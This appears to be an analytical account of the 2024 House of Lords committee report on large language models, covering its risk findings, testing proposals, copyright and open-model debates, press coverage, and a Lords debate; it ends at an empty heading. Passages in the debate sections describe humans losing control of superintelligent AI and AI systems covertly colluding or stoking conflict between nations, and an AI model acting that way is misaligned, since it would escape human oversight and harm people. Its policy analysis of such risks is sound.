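# How the House of Lords committee's 2024 report on large language models was received

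## What the report said and the policy it criticised

*Large language models and generative AI* is a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The committee published the report on 2 February 2024, three months after the UK government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It mainly criticised ministers for focusing too much on a narrow kind of AI safety and too little on commercial opportunities and more immediate harms. But it also called for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models, whereas the government was relying on voluntary agreements with developers.

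The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its select committees are small groups of members who take evidence on a subject and report on it. The Institute for Government distinguishes committees set up for a single issue from investigative committees that the House renews every session. The Communications and Digital Committee is one of the latter and covers the media, digital and creative industries. In 2024 it had thirteen members and was chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston. It cannot force the government to act on its recommendations, but it can count on publicity and a reply. According to UK Parliament, the government has undertaken to reply within two months when possible. However, in an answer of 9 March 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026) reproduces, the Leader of the House counted 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024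 to which the government had not replied in time.

The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence, with Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, as specialist adviser. It asked what was likely to happen over the next three years and what the UK should do about it. Opening the first hearing on 12 September 2023, Stowell said the committee wanted to look at "the here and now" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). When the committee called something unlikely, it mostly meant unlikely before early 2027, and it was referring to LLMs, which it had chosen as a contained case study, rather than AI as a whole.

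### The change in government policy during 2023

In March 2023 the government published a White Paper (a statement of policy plans) on AI regulation. It proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, apply five non-statutory principles, such as fairness and accountability, in their own sectors. That month ministers also announced an expert taskforce, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million and named it the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the broad class of general-purpose models that includes LLMs. At that point the taskforce's brief was largely to build the UK's own capability in the technology and encourage the adoption of safe models.

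The committee then traced how the government's emphasis moved towards AI safety. On 7 June the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on the subject, and on 18 June the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth as head of the taskforce. On 7 July DSIT announced the end of the AI Council, an expert body that had advised the government and promoted the use of AI in business since 2019. On 7 September the taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name chosen to mark its work on risks from the most advanced models. Two days later the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, the government confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a body for testing advanced AI, with a budget of about £400 million to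 the end of the decade. DSIT kept the taskforce's earlier work of increasing public-sector use of AI and building UK capability.

The committee's word for all this, "pivot", came from Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 17 October, Hall described a government so focused on safety and security risks that it was losing sight of its 2021 National AI Strategy, which included plans for skills and industrial adoption. Hall had sat on the AI Council and told members that official updates had stopped when the council ended. Her evidence is therefore stronger on the loss of the advisers than on what officials were still doing. Later in the exchange she conceded that not everything had stopped, and Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, which helps to commercialise research,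 called it "a question of degree".

Government witnesses partly disputed the charge. Dame Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told the committee that the work remained balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted that the "tone" had swung between innovation and risk, but attributed the closure of the two advisory bodies to a need for agility. Hogarth defended dealing with national security first and then turning to the opportunities. The committee itself listed several programmes that supported McLean's view. By its figures, the money announced for computing facilities in 2023 (£900 million in March and another £500 million in November) was also well above the Institute's budget for the whole decade. The case for a pivot is therefore strong on institutions and rhetoric but rather weaker on spending.

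The committee's concern about the shift was compatible with taking safety seriously. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company working on open models, had pointed out that people acquire AI safety skills largely by working on commercial models, so a country that builds and tests nothing will struggle to keep experts who can judge what others build. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that such a country would lose influence in talks on standards. The committee accepted both points. It praised the summit as "a significant achievement" and asked ministers to return to the ambitions of the National AI Strategy and the White Paper. It also asked them to appoint ethicists and social scientists to advise the Institute alongside the security specialists.

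### What the committee found on risk

The committee sorted the dangers by size, using a scale adapted from the government's National Risk Register. The scale runs from "minor" (one to eight deaths, or millions of pounds in damage) to "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds). Existential risk, a global threat to human life, is a separate category outside the scale.

The committee rated the near-term security risks between "minor" and "moderate", which on the scale it used means at most 200 deaths. It thought LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier and cheaper rather than create new ones, and it named cyberattacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation. On disinformation, it cited an estimate by Lyric Jain, head of the counter-disinformation firm Logically, that Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election had cost at least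 $10 million and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for about $1,000. The committee also identified bias, discrimination and the loss of personal data as societal harms.

Catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", but the committee would not rule them out, because nobody yet knew what the next generation of models could do and because open models were spreading. It described three plausible routes:

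- a model helps someone to make and release a biological or chemical agent;
- far more capable cyber tools act semi-autonomously and improve themselves;
- a model wired into critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, suddenly fails.

The committee's definition joins deaths and financial damage with "and/or" in paragraph 130 but with "and" in the formal conclusion, so it is not quite clear whether a purely financial disaster would count.

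The committee was troubled less by the odds of such an event than by the lack of any means of seeing it coming. McLean had told members that experts understood the warning signs of a pandemic well, but that nobody had set out the equivalent for the more catastrophic AI risks. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It wrote that there was no cause for panic, but that the Institute should publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators, "as an immediate priority". The request is odd for a report that many would read as a call to worry less about high-stakes safety. Some peers later objected to paragraphs 140 to 155, where the committee worked through both kinds of extreme risk.

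The committee was firmer on existential risk. It judged it "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten. It described the likelihood as a "remote chance" rather than zero, and wrote that some experts remained concerned about the longer term. The committee gave no percentages for these phrases, and "highly likely" could leave a ten-year risk that is large for an outcome as severe as the end of humanity.

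The committee's evidence on existential risk was thin and divided. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September records the testimony of the two main witnesses. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the LLM company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from these models, and certainly none comparable to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, partly agreed. He said current LLMs were not on the direct path to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, but were "a piece of the puzzle". He thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world, which humans manage by deciding at a high level (go to the meeting) and filling in the steps as they go. Russell could not say with certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop the missing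 pieces, and reported that some distinguished colleagues thought it might take as little as five. The committee's report quoted the 20-year figure but omitted the five-year estimate.

Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, had also objected to dismissing a risk because it is improbable. In October he told Hall that a meteor strike that wipes out life on earth is very unlikely, but that many people hold to the precautionary principle because it would be so serious. He asked whether the government had avoided the question of what to do about the remote chance that AI kills everyone. Hall replied that AI would not do that "in our lifetimes", and the conversation moved on to facial recognition and deepfakes. Apart from a sentence on the government's duty "to monitor all eventualities", the published report contains no real attempt to weigh the small probability against the size of the loss.

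In the executive summary, the committee wrote that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities", and "exaggerated" was the word that others repeated. The corresponding formal conclusion, paragraph 155, is milder. There the committee only hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew and responsible development increased. It kept the warning about distraction but did not call anybody's concern exaggerated, there or in the numbered list of conclusions at the back. The difference is one of substance as well as tone. A forecast that something will almost certainly not happen by 2027 is compatible with taking it seriously now, especially if the remedy takes many years to develop. Calling the concerns exaggerated is a judgement on the people who worry, and chapter 5 does not supply the argument for it.

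### The request for mandatory safety tests

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early access to their models for safety research, and further pledges on testing followed at Bletchley. The committee welcomed these promises but thought it naïve to rely on them for long. It said the recent turmoil over OpenAI's governance had shown that the executives who make a promise can leave suddenly. It also expected powerful models to come from countries where Britain has less goodwill, and Camrose confirmed that no testing agreement existed with any Chinese firm. The committee could also find no clear power to stop the release of a dangerous model, or to recall it, if a developer ignored the government's advice.

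The committee therefore recommended that the government develop mandatory tests for "high-risk high-impact models", whose results developers would be expected to share. The tests would be backed by powers to require compliance with safety recommendations, suspend a release, and order a market recall or the removal of a model from hosting sites where there was a credible threat to public safety. The AI Safety Institute would work out with industry, regulators and civil society which models to cover. The committee found that size, computing power, cost and capability were all imperfect predictors of danger, and that capability was probably the best and the hardest to measure. It also did not specify what a model would have to do to pass. McLean had told members that no AI test yet matched even the first stage of a drug trial.

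Russell had wanted something stricter. He told members that a nuclear power operator must show an acceptably low failure rate before building anything, and that regulators should put the same burden on AI developers even if none of them could currently meet it. The committee reported his argument but did not adopt his conclusion. It also advised against extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs because it considered the technology too new. That advice fits poorly with its own request, since a minister would presumably need new statutory powers to suspend a release, and the committee did not say where they should come from.

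### Open models, closed models and regulatory capture

Much of the report concerns who will control the technology. Developers of open-access models publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and sometimes the code and data, so that others can use and change the model. The committee avoided the more familiar term "open source" because people dispute what it covers. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and control access. Open models are cheaper and easier to inspect, but Google DeepMind warned that anyone can remove their safeguards and that no one can recall the models after release. Closed models give more control, but a few firms could end up holding all of it. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, reminded members that earlier neglect of competition had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing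 providers".

The committee asked the government to make market competition an explicit aim of policy, but said this did not mean backing open models at the expense of closed ones "or vice versa". It accepted that highly capable open models posed a credible security risk, but rejected a ban as disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked the Institute to find ways of tracking models after release.

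Regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern, connected the questions of competition and safety. It can happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack expertise rely on the companies that have it. The committee judged the risk "real and growing". It reported a concern that people who had built the most powerful models were steering the safety debate towards catastrophe and away from copyright, bias and reliability. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned of a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims of risk. As an investor in technology companies, the firm has its own reasons to dislike regulation, and the committee acknowledged elsewhere that organisations may have an interest in exaggerating or downplaying risk.

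Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was a more disinterested witness. The committee quoted him on "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". In the 12 September transcript, he added in the same sentence that there were also "serious and important points" about security and about bad actors getting hold of the models. As a remedy, the committee asked for outside challenge to policy inside DSIT and the regulators, public consultation on technical standards, and more openness about the financial interests of senior appointees. It had questioned Hogarth about past investments in AI companies, and said that nothing suggested a link between those investments, the appointment and the change in policy.

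### Copyright

The committee had "even deeper concerns" about copyright. Developers had trained LLMs on huge amounts of books, journalism and other work, and rights holders said much of it was used without permission or payment. OpenAI replied that leading models could not be trained without copyrighted material and that, in its view, the law did not forbid training. Microsoft argued that copyright protects expression, not ideas, so mining text that anyone may lawfully read should not require a licence. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property lawyer at Brunel University London, thought the comparison with reading was misleading because the developers' purpose was plainly commercial.

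The committee called the legal question complex and did not settle it, but said bluntly that it was not fair for technology firms to profit from such work without permission or compensation. It criticised the government just as bluntly. Camrose would not tell members how the government currently understood the law and preferred to wait for the courts, which a Meta executive estimated could take a decade or more. The committee wanted the government to publish its view. If talks on a voluntary code had not succeeded by spring 2024, it said, ministers should set out options for resolving the dispute, including legislation if necessary. It also said rights holders should get a way to check whether a developer had used their work in training. It took no position on whether creators should have to opt in or opt out.

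People on any side of the argument over AI risk could find a line to quote in the report, often on the same page. In a single bullet point of the executive summary, the committee said the blind spot needed "immediate attention", demanded mandatory tests, called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments, and used the word "exaggerated" in the last sentence.

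## Press coverage and responses from companies, researchers and rights holders

Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AI will not be a ‘mass destroyer of jobs’, warns BoE boss* quoted the committee's own headline for the report, "UK will miss AI goldrush unless the government adopts a more positive vision". The Press Association quoted Baroness Stowell's accompanying statement at length in a story that the radio station LBC put online early on the morning of publication, *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out* (2024). Stowell warned against losing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". She did not want "exaggerated predictions of an AI driven apocalypse" from some tech firms to push ministers into policies that would close down open-source development or exclude smaller companies. She added that the government should not become "distracted by sci-fi end-of-the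 world scenarios".

Stowell's wording is livelier than the report's. Neither "goldrush" nor "apocalypse" appears in the executive summary. In paragraph 23 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called "sci-fi scenarios of a robot apocalypse" implausible, but it was discussing LLMs connected to machines that can move. Stowell's phrase about far-off risks closely resembles one in paragraph 46, where the committee cited the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, for the concern that dominant firms may distract policymakers "with far-off, improbable risks". The institute was making a point about lobbying, which Stowell turned into a description of the risks themselves.

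Stowell named cyberattacks and child abuse images as the most concerning dangers. Her seven paragraphs in the press release mentioned neither the call for mandatory tests nor the lack of warning signs for a catastrophe. The rest of the release apparently covered both, since three outlets printed almost the same sentence about "the lack of early warning indicators", followed by the call for tests, and are unlikely to have written it independently. Journalists who left these points out probably had access to them.

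### What journalists kept and left out

Of ten online articles about the report from February 2024, four mentioned a goldrush in their headlines: LBC's, Silicon UK's *Lords*, Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*, and Greenberg's *House of Lords Warns UK Could Miss Out on AI Goldrush* for the technology site DIGIT. Another three led with the criticism of government strategy: Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords*, International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, and Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs*.

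The other three headlines focused on different subjects: the Governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, in the BBC's *AI will not be mass destroyer of jobs*; copyright in the trade title Press Gazette's *Copyright, news and gen AI* (Tobitt, 2024); and the welcome from two publishing bodies in The Bookseller.

| Article | Subject of the headline | Mandatory tests mentioned | Missing warning signs mentioned | New outside comment on the report |
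|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | Goldrush | Yes | No | DSIT |
| Silicon UK | Goldrush | No | No | DSIT |
| Greenberg | Goldrush | Yes | Yes | None |
| Decision Marketing | Apocalypse and goldrush | Yes | No | None |
| Research Live | Too much focus on safety | Yes | No | None |
| International Business Times UK | Safety focus | Yes | No | None |
| Computing | More positive vision | No | No | None |
| BBC | Jobs | No | No | DSIT |
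| Tobitt | Copyright | No | No | News publishers |
| The Bookseller | Publishers' welcome | Yes | Yes | Book publishers and a licensing body |

Six of the ten articles mention the tests, but only two mention the missing warning signs, and neither point appears in a headline. Five include a new comment on the report from outside the committee. In three of those, it comes from a DSIT spokesperson, who replied "We do not accept this" and pointed to government spending on both AI adoption and safety research. Bailey spoke only about jobs. None of the ten includes a comment on the report from an AI researcher, although Computing and International Business Times UK quoted evidence that witnesses had given months earlier.

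This small sample of what could be found comes mostly from the trade press and includes no national newspaper. The proportions also depend on which articles are counted. Four more contain neither the tests nor the missing warning signs: one each from Tech Monitor and UKAuthority, Faragher's (2024) *Bank of England and Lords Committee urge employers to adapt to AI*, and Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking*. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, ran a long explainer a week later, so lack of space does not explain every omission. With these four included, the tests appear in six of fourteen articles and the warning signs in two.

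Some journalists also changed the committee's meaning. Stowell had attributed the exaggerated predictions to tech firms, but Greenberg attributed them to the government, and Decision Marketing wrote of a government "obsession" with the AI apocalypse. UKAuthority turned the "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture into a risk of regulations stifling the market, but capture concerns whose interests the rules serve, not how many there are. The BBC thought the committee was more or less telling the country to "go easy on the red tape". That fits the committee's advice against extensive legislation on LLMs, but fits badly with compulsory tests and with the new investigatory and sanctioning powers the committee wanted for some regulators.

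Stowell made a better argument in her BBC interview than the press statement did. She feared that Britain would end up as "the safety people", and said no safety expert would be credible unless the country was also developing the technology. Moez Draief had made much the same point to the committee, and it holds whether or not the danger of extinction is exaggerated.

The report also gave some basis for pairing the committee with Bailey, who thought people would learn to work with the machines. Faragher noted in Personnel Today that the committee had found no "plausible evidence of imminent widespread AI‑induced unemployment". But the pairing meant that readers of both articles were first introduced to the committee as optimistic about jobs.

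### Legal summaries and a surprised industry

Lawyers and trade bodies mostly reproduced more of the report than the news articles did. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon reprinted all ten core recommendations of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, including the tests, the blind spot and the word "exaggerated". SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), from the Society for Computers and Law, also included the tests and the missing indicators, though much of its wording matches the news articles and presumably comes from the press release. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) began with the committee's support for the government's "overall approach" before turning to the criticism.

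*House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the technology trade association techUK, summarised the report the same day without praising or criticising it. It listed the tests and the lack of warning indicators. On existential risk, it repeated the point about distracting policymakers but left out the word "exaggerated", so it was closer to the committee's formal conclusion than most of the news articles were.

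*The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024), written for a legal bulletin of the European Audiovisual Observatory, covered regulation and copyright in more detail than any of the news articles but omitted the mandatory tests. Antoniou, an academic at the University of Essex, also quoted the line about "apocalyptic concerns" being exaggerated and cited paragraph 23 for it, but that paragraph contains only the remark about robots. The quoted words match those in several news articles, so they probably come from the press release.

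Tech Monitor was the only one of these outlets to report surprise. It wrote that unnamed "industry observers" had not expected the committee's intervention because the government was already hands-off. Ministers had left the industry to the existing regulators, but this is mostly consistent with the committee's complaint, which was that the government's priorities were tilted too far towards safety. For the riskiest models, the committee wanted more binding rules than ministers did.

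Carolina Sanchez, an assurance technologist at Cambridge Consultants, was the only critic Tech Monitor named. She argued that putting safety first does not stifle innovation and that clear rules speed it up, although regulators' procedures can slow it down. Tech Monitor presented this as disagreement with the committee. But the committee had also called for accredited standards and common auditing methods, partly because they would help businesses adopt AI, so Sanchez's objection is stronger against the headlines than against the report.

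### Open models and competition

The committee drew much of its view of open models from people with a financial or professional interest in the subject, all of whom gave evidence before the report was published. Ben Brooks of Stability AI asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". The committee's recommendation uses nearly the same words but asks only for "market competition", leaving out open innovation.

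Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence argued for openness, telling the committee that open-source software had let Google compete with Microsoft in the early days of the internet and that large technology firms now preferred closed ecosystems "because they do not want to be disrupted". Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, argued that openness makes models more transparent and lets a wider community improve them.

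Microsoft and Google told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that they generally supported open technology but considered the security risks of powerful open LLMs significant enough to warrant more guardrails. Both companies had a commercial reason to want guardrails that would burden open competitors. Google owns Google DeepMind and had a relationship with Anthropic, Microsoft backed OpenAI, and the committee associated all three laboratories with closed models.

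The security argument against open models can be right even if some who make it have a commercial interest. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made a version of it without that interest. He said the government would be "very much in favour" of open models if it could freeze them in their current state, but he worried about what the next generation would offer malicious users. As a compromise, the committee asked that regulation not stifle providers of low-risk open models.

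OpenUK, which represents open technology, asked for rules that distinguish between different kinds of openness, which it compared to cars and lorries. Getty Images, which was suing Stability AI at the time over the use of its photographs in training, warned that open models might escape their obligations through "gaps in the fabric of regulations". Industry groups had also formed on both sides of the debate over open models. The committee listed the Frontier Model Forum, led by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Alliance, backed by Meta and IBM.

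The evidence shows whose arguments the committee found useful in 2023, not who approved of the report. A company could be quoted in it and still dislike its conclusions. The same is true of the Open Markets Institute, whose views on capture the committee took from an already published article.

One witness responded after publication. Nathan Benaich, an investor at Air Street Capital, had given evidence on the economic benefits of LLMs and put the notes for that session online. On 2 February, Air Street Press added an update at the top welcoming the report, which it described as a call to "reject the safety panic + regulatory capture" and urgently improve the UK's capabilities. Benaich had made similar arguments in the notes, suspecting that the big laboratories were abandoning open source mainly for commercial reasons. Benaich also thought that large companies liked licensing schemes because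 these would hamper open competitors, and complained that researchers in Britain had access to fewer than 1,000 of the specialised chips used for AI, when a government review had recommended 3,000.

But "safety panic" was Benaich's phrase. The committee had accepted that highly capable open models posed a credible security risk, whereas Benaich did not think any frontier model likely to become open in the near future would be powerful enough to pose a serious one. They were closer on testing. Benaich thought developers obviously had to make sure a model had gone through "appropriate auditing and testing" before release, though the notes do not call for a legal requirement and oppose heavy regulation based on hypothetical risks. As an investor in AI companies, Benaich also stands to gain from more public computing power and lighter rules. One line from one investor is weak evidence of how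 supporters of open models in general received the report.

### Near-term harms and copyright

There is little recorded praise from people concerned mainly with bias, privacy or disinformation, although the committee wanted ministers to pay more attention to these problems. The closest came from the Advertising Association, which said in *Lords Committee Issues Response to LLMs and Generative AI* that it was "pleased" the committee had recognised the potential of LLMs for its industry and cited its optimism. It also agreed with the call for "better assessments and guardrails", which in the report's executive summary concerns discrimination, bias and data protection. Advertisers want to use LLMs to tailor what customers see, so they benefit if the public trusts the technology. The association did not specify in its brief response which guardrails it would accept.

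Rights holders were much more forthcoming. The Publishers Association welcomed the report on the day of publication. Its chief executive, Dan Conway, who had given evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023, was happy to see the committee "backing many of our key arguments". He listed permission and payment for copyrighted work, support for licensing, transparency about its use, and legislation if necessary. The association also wrote of "mass infringement" by LLMs, going further than the committee, which had left the legal question open. Law360's *Ban Copyright Exploitation In AI Models, Lords Urge UK Gov't* (2024) also made the committee's position sound firmer than it was, reporting that it wanted new laws when the report had asked for legislation only if needed.

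Tom West, chief executive of Publishers' Licensing Services, told The Bookseller that AI's benefits could not come at the expense of the creative industries. West recommended a mix of direct and voluntary collective licensing, and wanted the market for these licences to develop with demand.

In InPublishing's *NMA responds to report*, Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, said it was "right" that the report reflected concern about developers who train on copyrighted work without consent. He asked the government to make clear how copyright law applies and to set out options for legislation if necessary, as the committee had recommended. InPublishing also reported that the National Union of Journalists highlighted the proposal that rights holders should be able to check training data. In its earlier evidence, the union had also asked for sanctions on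 developers who break the rules and new routes to redress so that journalists themselves receive fair compensation. Publishers and journalists both want AI companies to pay, but they may disagree about who should receive the money.

Several of the committee's recommendations resemble requests publishers had made during the inquiry, some of which Tobitt quoted separately from the reactions. The Financial Times had urged ministers to state a policy without waiting years for the courts, and the committee also told the government to publish its view. DMG Media, which owns the Mail, had explained that Google did not make clear which of its several web crawlers fed its search engine and which fed AI, so a publisher that blocked them risked losing readers who arrive through search. The committee recommended that developers disclose whether their crawlers collect training data.

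The publishers got only part of what they wanted, as the committee did not choose between requiring developers to get permission in advance and letting publishers opt out. Guardian Media Group had argued for permission in advance, partly because it had found ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, running a crawler on UK news sites without publishing the code needed to block it. Getty dismissed opt-out schemes as "ask for forgiveness later", while OpenAI offered publishers an opt-out.

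Academic reaction on copyright is harder to find. Brunel University's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee* noted that the report featured recommendations by the university's Hayleigh Bosher, who had argued that the legal exception for temporary copies is narrow and does not cover LLMs. A university's notice about its own witness is weak evidence of what other copyright scholars thought.

The Publishers Association later criticised the government's reply to the report for lacking "any tangible commitments", according to The Bookseller. The two publishing bodies, the News Media Association and the journalists' union were the report's clearest supporters outside Parliament, but in welcoming it they supported its chapter on copyright and did not comment on extinction, catastrophic risk or the mandatory tests.

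## What peers and AI-safety advocates said about catastrophic risk

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, almost ten months after publication and four months after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. Twelve peers spoke, including the minister, and six of them had served on the committee during the inquiry. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) shows that most speakers talked mainly about copyright, computing power and regulation. The House agreed to "take note" of the report, which does not commit anyone to the report's conclusions.

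Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not taken part in the inquiry, made the fullest case that the committee had played down the gravest risks. He accepted that LLMs would bring great benefits but described two kinds of danger. The first was that people might misuse the technology. He thought tight international rules might limit this, but he did not know how to stop anyone working in places without rules. The second, which was his main worry, was that humans would lose control of AI systems that had become more intelligent than they are. He saw no obvious answer to that.

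### Lord Strasburger's case against the report

Strasburger began by quoting the committee's finding, in paragraph 141, that there were no agreed warning indicators for a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities". He thought its call for "sober consideration" far too mild, but he left out its urgent request for such indicators in paragraph 142. Their absence is still a good reason for unease, because it ought to lower confidence in the committee's judgement that a catastrophe was unlikely within three years.

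Strasburger then turned to existential risk and joked that a three-year assurance was "not very reassuring" for anyone who hoped to live longer than that. He did not mention that the committee had also said, in the same sentence of paragraph 154, that such risks were highly unlikely to materialise within ten years. His joke is weaker with that included, but the committee did little to support the longer forecast. In paragraph 153 it cited surveys in which some industry respondents saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, while others thought this unlikely. The figure is compatible with the forecast, since human-level AI is not itself a disaster, but the committee never explained how it got from the figure to the forecast.

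Strasburger also counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259 and concluded that the committee had not taken the subject very seriously. His count is correct, but another thirteen paragraphs cover catastrophic risk and six more cover the uncontrolled spread of open models. Counting paragraphs is also a poor test of an inquiry that deliberately limited itself to LLMs and the next three years. The content of the seven paragraphs is better evidence for his complaint. In them, the committee compared the possible death toll with estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths in a nuclear war between superpowers, but did not use the comparison in its conclusion.

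His last objection was to the committee's hope that concern about existential risk would decline. He told the House that he was not happy to rely on hope. He left the words "and responsible development increases" out of his quotation, and did not mention that the committee also gave the government a duty to monitor in the same paragraph. Monitoring is a little more than hope, but it is all the committee asked for in that paragraph, and it does not by itself reduce the danger.

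### What the insurance argument needs

Strasburger based these complaints on a more general argument from a talk by Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Rees had said that it is worth paying "a substantial premium" to guard against a potentially devastating event, as people do when they insure a house against fire. Strasburger added that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster, so action must be taken even if the probability is very low.

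An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the UK over the next decade, that 70 million people would die, and that the government values preventing each death at £2 million. The loss would be £140 trillion, and the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) would be £140 billion. A programme costing £400 million, roughly the AI Safety Institute's budget to the end of the decade, would pay for itself if it lowered the probability by about 3 in a million, which is less than a third of 1% of the assumed risk.

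The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance is only 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is £14 million, and the £400 million would not be worth spending even if it removed the danger completely. Reducing the risk may also cost much more than a research budget. Rules that cost the economy £2.8 billion a year, about a thousandth of national output, would cost £28 billion over the decade. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, as originally assumed, those rules would have to remove at least a fifth of the risk to be worthwhile.

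So the argument holds only if the probability is not vanishingly small and, above all, the precaution works. Fire insurance pays the householder after the fire, but here the money has to buy prevention. Strasburger did not say what would prevent a loss of control, and he had already doubted that rules could reach every developer. A critic could add that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses would justify spending on almost any imaginable disaster. A supporter could reply that the example counts only British lives and leaves out future generations. The committee did not put a number on its phrase "remote chance", so the report cannot settle the matter. The committee did want some precautions, including compulsory tests and more work from the Institute on catastrophic risk.

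### Support from two Labour peers

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, who had sat on the committee, told the House that it had not been unanimous in its optimism. At the start of the inquiry its adviser, Michael Wooldridge, had urged members not to dwell on the negatives, and Griffiths had expressed "a dissentient view". He was describing the committee's early discussions and did not say he had opposed the final text. But in September 2023, after hearing an account of how AI might end civilisation, he told Stuart Russell that it had "frightened the life out of me".

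Griffiths based his argument on conversations with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project to build the first atomic bomb once it was clear that Germany was not making one. Rotblat later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on the Pugwash conferences. Griffiths concluded that discoveries can become dangerous when people use them for profit or war, and that the public needs warnings from scientists who know the work from the inside. His example was Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the risks. Hinton's inside knowledge is a reason to listen to him, though other insiders disagree.

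Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, recommended it warmly and agreed that the previous government had moved too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes safety. But he also said that AI could pose an extinction risk and that catastrophic events, though not imminent, called for "a regulatory response". He argued that medicine and defence have guard-rails against risks to humanity, and asked the minister whether flexible rules for AI should provide them too. As his speech shows, one can think that ministers neglected AI's opportunities and still want them to legislate against the worst outcomes, though much of the press coverage had treated these as a single question.

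### The case against letting fear lead

Baroness Stowell opened the debate by saying that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation", and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. Baroness Wheatcroft, another member of the committee, warned against "a climate of fear", but called careful regulation essential and wanted countries to co-ordinate it. Neither dismissed the worst risks, and Stowell asked for better warning indicators for biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failures, which she said mattered more as AI became able to direct itself. She had made neither point in her February press statement. She also repeated the call for mandatory tests, but only for the largest and riskiest models, to avoid burdening new companies.

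In her closing reply to Strasburger and Griffiths, Stowell denied that the committee had treated risk lightly. She said it had learned that the argument about existential threat was partly a "power struggle" within the technology industry, and that it had been wary of advice that would concentrate power in a few firms. This explains the committee's caution about its witnesses, but it is not evidence of how likely a disaster is, because a company can exaggerate a real danger for its own benefit. Stowell did not respond to the argument that an irreversible loss deserves special weight.

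The committee's own evidence included a better answer to Strasburger, though only for the short term. Phil Blunsom of Cohere distinguished the risks of LLMs from those of AI in general and put LLMs in the "limited risk" group, according to the transcript of the 19 September hearing, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The committee's report quoted him as seeing no "strong existential risk" from LLMs, but left out the end of his sentence, which weakened the claim somewhat by limiting it to risks that need a national response like that to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

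Russell was less reassuring about the abilities researchers might soon add to AI, especially long-term planning. He explained why AI still lacked this ability by comparing the game of Go with the physical world. The program AlphaGo can look 60 or 70 moves ahead, but for a robot that sends its motors 1,000 commands a second, that many steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. He said AI would become far more useful and far more dangerous if researchers found out how humans plan at a higher level.

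Russell also described how AI could cause a disaster without any single system being superhuman. Simple learning algorithms that set prices can learn to collude without communicating. He suggested that AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might similarly, and gradually, make Western countries and China more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. This is speculative, and causing a war is very different from colluding on prices. But Blunsom's answer was about how capable LLMs are and does not address this scenario, which the committee also left out of its seven paragraphs.

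### The minister's reply

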